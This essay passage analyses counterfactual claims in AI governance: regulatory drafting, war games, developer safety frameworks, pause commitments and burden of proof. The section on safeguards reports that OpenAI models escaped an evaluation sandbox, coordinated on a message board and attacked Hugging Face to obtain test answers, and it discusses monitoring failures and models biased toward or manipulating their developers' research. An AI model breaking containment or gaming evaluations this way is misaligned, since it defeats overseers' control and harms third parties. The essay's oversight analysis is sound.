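The presenter also dismissed most of the text in the preambles to these documents as "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to give its reasons for a rule, including what it expects to happen with and without the rule. If Gemini writes the preamble, it will supply counterfactuals that nobody asked for, and someone proofreading it is unlikely to question them. Federal rules must also rest on reasoned decision-making, and the reasons a chatbot writes after officials have chosen a rule may not be why they chose it.

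Repealing a rule also depends on a counterfactual about the harm the rule prevents. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency's use of AI, however, appeared to lag behind its stated intentions, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026).

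Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee publishes opinions on the quality of impact assessments, in which government departments estimate the costs and benefits of proposed regulations. The committee (2025) found AI useful for searching its past opinions and writing first drafts of routine ones. But when examining an assessment, the tools could check only whether it had followed the Treasury's method. They could not identify its critical weaknesses or judge whether its assumptions were defensible in the circumstances. The committee also had trouble making the tools suitably critical. With one prompt the AI objected to everything, and with a milder one it missed real gaps.

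The committee judged the tools it had in late 2025. It could test whether newer models do better by giving them old assessments whose flaws it has already identified. It is also considering letting departments submit drafts for AI feedback before the formal review, but worries that this would teach people to game the system. That worry is reasonable, because a department could use a chatbot to reword a doubtful assumption until the committee's chatbot stopped flagging it, without finding any new evidence for it.

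The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes AI tools that simulate the outcomes of a policy. The closest American equivalent that uses language models is in war games.

### War games

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military, announced its GenWar Lab in 2025. The lab uses language models in games and tabletop exercises that let commanders explore possible conflicts (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). Human players take part alongside AI agents, which act as their staff advisers or as enemy leaders, according to *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (Army Times, 2025).

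Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes one of the laboratory's systems, which connects a language model to an established military simulation. The simulation uses physics to calculate what happens, such as whether a missile reaches a ship. This removes one source of invented facts, but the physics cannot show whether the enemy's leaders would have fired the missile. According to the US Army War College's journal War Room (2026), a few seminars at the college used language models to speed up adjudication, which means deciding the result of each move. The models there helped with the task that GenWar Sim leaves to physics, though the purpose was teaching.

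Breaking Defense (2025) reports that experts at the laboratory consider war games a low-risk use of language models, and that parts of the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies have shown interest. The game itself is low-risk because a bad move in a simulation harms nobody. The risk comes later, if the enemy backs down in nine games out of ten and a planner treats this as a 90% probability, because ten runs of one model show only what that model tends to write about such enemies.

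### How much harm one more model adds

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Some of the most important clauses are counterfactuals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers of biological and chemical risk. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The suggested baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023.

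A developer can test part of such a claim by randomly assigning novices to use either the model or only older tools, then comparing how well the two groups do on harmless laboratory tasks. Whether the results would carry over to a real attack remains a judgment, because nobody can let the participants carry one out.

The choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% with the tools of 2021, and ten successive models each raise it by 0.2 percentage points. Each model adds little risk compared with its predecessor, but by the tenth the risk is three times what it was in 2021. Or suppose four companies release equally capable models, any one of which is enough to help an attacker. Withdrawing one would not reduce the risk, so each company can truthfully report that its own model adds none. The same problem arises in the example of the business that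 either contracts or acquisitions alone would have ruined.

A fixed baseline avoids both errors, but it doesn't show what a company would achieve by withholding its next model. That may be very little once anyone can download a model that gives the same help. Anthropic's policy allows for this argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis, but requires the company to compare its models with its rivals' and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to hold the company to its mission, must also approve the report, but no regulator or outside reviewer has to agree.

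### What rivals would do

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, based on a counterfactual. It argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that this situation has not yet arisen.

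The commitments that replaced it depend on evidence about competitors. Anthropic promises to delay as long as necessary if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon have a model able to automate AI research. It also promises to match its rivals' precautions if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If the evidence is unclear, neither promise binds the company, though the policy says that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

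OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). It may not last, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

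Each clause is defensible alone, but together they could weaken both companies' commitments. If a third company carelessly released a model, OpenAI could loosen its requirements in response. Anthropic could then no longer say that all its competitors have strong safety measures, so its promise to match them would lapse. A forecast of what rivals would do therefore has to include how they would interpret one another's clauses.

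On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, which provided a small test of how rivals respond when one company pauses. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay applied to the release of the company's latest model and its use by employees, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back the training of its next generation. These are different antecedents, since rivals lose less by ignoring a late release than by ignoring a halt in training. Six weeks is also too short to show how rivals would respond to a year-long pause, and there is no comparison group because every rival heard the news at the same time.

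Even the cost of the delay is hard to establish. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, but Nolan also reports rumours over the preceding weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption. Nobody can say what the shares would have done without the rumours, so the rise may not show that investors reward caution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the theory behind Anthropic, which is that by building AI carefully, the company could lower the overall risk compared with a world without it. He argues that Anthropic's record supports this strategy. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also admits that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier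 Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that the standard it pulls them towards is far too low.

Neither of them says what would take Anthropic's place, the question that decided *Grain Processing*. Without the company, its staff might have made other laboratories more careful or faster, or they might have left the field. Amodei's story about recruits is evidence that one mechanism works, but it doesn't show that the mechanism outweighs the acceleration.

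### Whether a safeguard would have stopped an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, about 1,200 agents had co-operated on a message board they improvised, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

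This is a negative counterfactual, which is usually easier to support, and running the recorded activity through the guardrails could check it. But detecting an attack does not stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to the message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. An internal team had already noticed an agent using a message board in late May.

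If the guardrails had a 95% chance of raising an alarm and staff had a 40% chance of acting on it, the chance of stopping the attack would be 38%. The staff's response would matter much less if the guardrails cut off the activity automatically. The agents might also have responded to a block by trying another route, which can't be determined by replaying what they did. Anyone who uses the incident to argue for a safeguard should say which step the safeguard would have changed.

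### Who checks the answers

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the Hugging Face incident from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI began a programme of embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the programme's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

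These assessors can expose a false claim about a safeguard. Their assignment at OpenAI covers the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they would not have to check a claim about how a competitor would respond to a pause. METR's presence at both companies gives it a rare view of two rivals, but a mistake in its methods would affect its work at both.

Anthropic also requires outside review of a risk report, but only when either the report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits information readers need to assess the risk, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on AI developers. They publish their disagreements but cannot block a decision.

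The rules on financial interests cover people and organisations, so a reviewer could apparently use Claude to analyse a report about Claude without breaking them. Anthropic recognises part of this danger in its policy. It expects that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence in case those systems have manipulated the research.

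A model can give a skewed answer without scheming. Suppose Anthropic asked Claude whether pausing AI development would make the world less safe. Anthropic would have a commercial interest in the answer and would choose the wording of the question. It also chose which answers to reward in training, and the training data probably includes its published arguments against pausing. No court would consider a human consultant independent if the company had trained them, supplied the documents they relied on and could alter how they think.

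A simple check is to describe the same situation but name a different company. If the model advises the rival to pause and Anthropic to continue, its advice is biased towards its developer. Anthropic can also ask a competitor's model the same question, and let an outside assessor write the prompts and publish every run. Agreement between two developers' models would still be weak evidence that pausing is useless, because both companies benefit from that conclusion and both models were trained on the same essays.

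### Why these cases are harder than damages claims

A court estimating an overcharge can usually find a similar market for comparison, and economists can test their methods on past mergers, but no leading AI developer has ever stopped development for a year while its rivals continued. An analyst can look to arms control or moratoriums on genetic research, but would have to explain how those cases are relevant to an AI pause, as Joiner's experts could not do for the studies they relied on.

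The Lucas critique is that people react to the policy, but they also react to the forecast itself. Suppose two companies will each pause only if they think the other is more likely than not to do the same. A respected model forecasts a 20% chance that either will pause. Both read this and carry on, so the forecast looks accurate. If it had been 80%, both would have paused, and it would have looked just as accurate. A record of accurate forecasts cannot show which one was right, because each would have made itself true. This problem doesn't arise with a damages report, because the report can't change what happened in the past.

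A wrong damages award can be reversed on appeal or repaid, but a released pathogen or a stolen model can't be recalled, and the people who relied on the wrong forecast may get no chance to learn from it. In a damages claim, the opposing party also has money at stake and hires an expert to challenge the but-for world. When a company decides whether its model is safe enough, the people who would be harmed are mostly absent. Outside assessors partly fill the role of an opposing party, but they work by agreement with the company. A government could pay a team to argue the other side, with the same access and models as the company.

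### Forecasts, or only hypotheses

The best argument for using machine forecasts is that officials will act on some counterfactual anyway. A minister who refuses to consult a model still has to guess what the policy would do, and people tend to overestimate effects, as DellaVigna and Vivalt found. Recent models did fairly well on Vivalt's unseen trials. Few ministers would let anyone record their guesses and score them later, but officials can do this with a model's forecasts.

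But a model's success on trials is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of a national reform, and almost no evidence that it can predict a race between AI companies. This is the argument for using models only to suggest hypotheses. A hypothesis from an unreliable source can still be useful because someone else checks it. If an AI playing an enemy admiral blockades a port that the planners had ignored, they can check whether the enemy has enough ships without knowing how often the model is right. Limiting models to hypotheses also reduces the damage if many governments consult the same few models and adopt the same mistakes.

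Where a model has been accurate on a set of similar questions with known answers, officials can use its probability as one input. For other questions, they should ask it for mechanisms, side effects and possible reactions, and leave out the probability. That is hard to do once they have seen a figure such as "80%", so it helps to write down their own estimate before consulting the model.

### Who should bear the uncertainty

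When the evidence cannot settle a counterfactual, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. American courts often resolve the doubt against a proven wrongdoer. That reasoning does not apply to a developer that has broken no law, so policymakers need another basis for deciding who should bear the burden.

Suppose withholding a model for a year would cost the public €10 billion in lost benefits but prevent a possible harm. If the harm is a computer outage costing €50 billion, withholding is worthwhile when the risk is above 20%. If it is an irreversible catastrophe costing €10 trillion, the break-even risk is 0.1%. Suppose also that the evidence supports a risk of 10% to 30% for the outage and 0.01% to 1% for the catastrophe. Both ranges include the break-even point, so these estimates don't settle whether withholding is worthwhile in either case.

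| Who has to prove the case | Outage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, that the risk is low enough | Withhold | Withhold |
| Whoever proposes the restriction, that the risk is too high | Release | Release |
| The developer, but only if the harm is irreversible | Release | Withhold |

Placing the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because the developer creates the risk, profits from it and holds most of the evidence. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe, with more evidence as the danger becomes harder to rule out. OpenAI similarly reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. But nobody can rule out every imagined disaster, and language models can now produce hundreds of them. A strict version of the rule would therefore block useful products because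 of fears that no evidence supports.

Placing the burden on whoever proposes a restriction prevents that, and it protects benefits that nobody would notice losing. But the regulator may be unable to get the evidence, or may get it only after the harm has happened. Liability can correct some of these errors. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety laws, but that liability alone is not enough. Liability could cover the outage, but the damage from the catastrophe would be more than any company could pay for.

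A rule that depends on irreversibility is the most reasonable of the three, although someone must decide which harms count as irreversible. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that AI would have found. Amodei argues that stopping altogether would also risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The rule still requires a forecast, and an unusually precise one. A model with errors of a few percentage points could help with the outage but could not distinguish a 0.01% risk from a 1% risk.

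A short delay is sometimes better than either releasing the model now or withholding it for a year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is known to be 0.05%, so that releasing the model now has an expected loss of €5 billion. That is better than withholding it for a year, which would cost €10 billion. But a three-month delay would cost only €2.5 billion. If it gave testers an 80% chance of finding and fixing the flaw, the expected loss from catastrophe would fall to €1 billion, for a total of €3.5 billion. The case for waiting depends on how quickly testers find flaws, which past incidents can help to estimate. It doesn't require a counterfactual forecast of what rivals would do.

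According to Nolan, Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. At OpenAI, more than a month passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack on Hugging Face.
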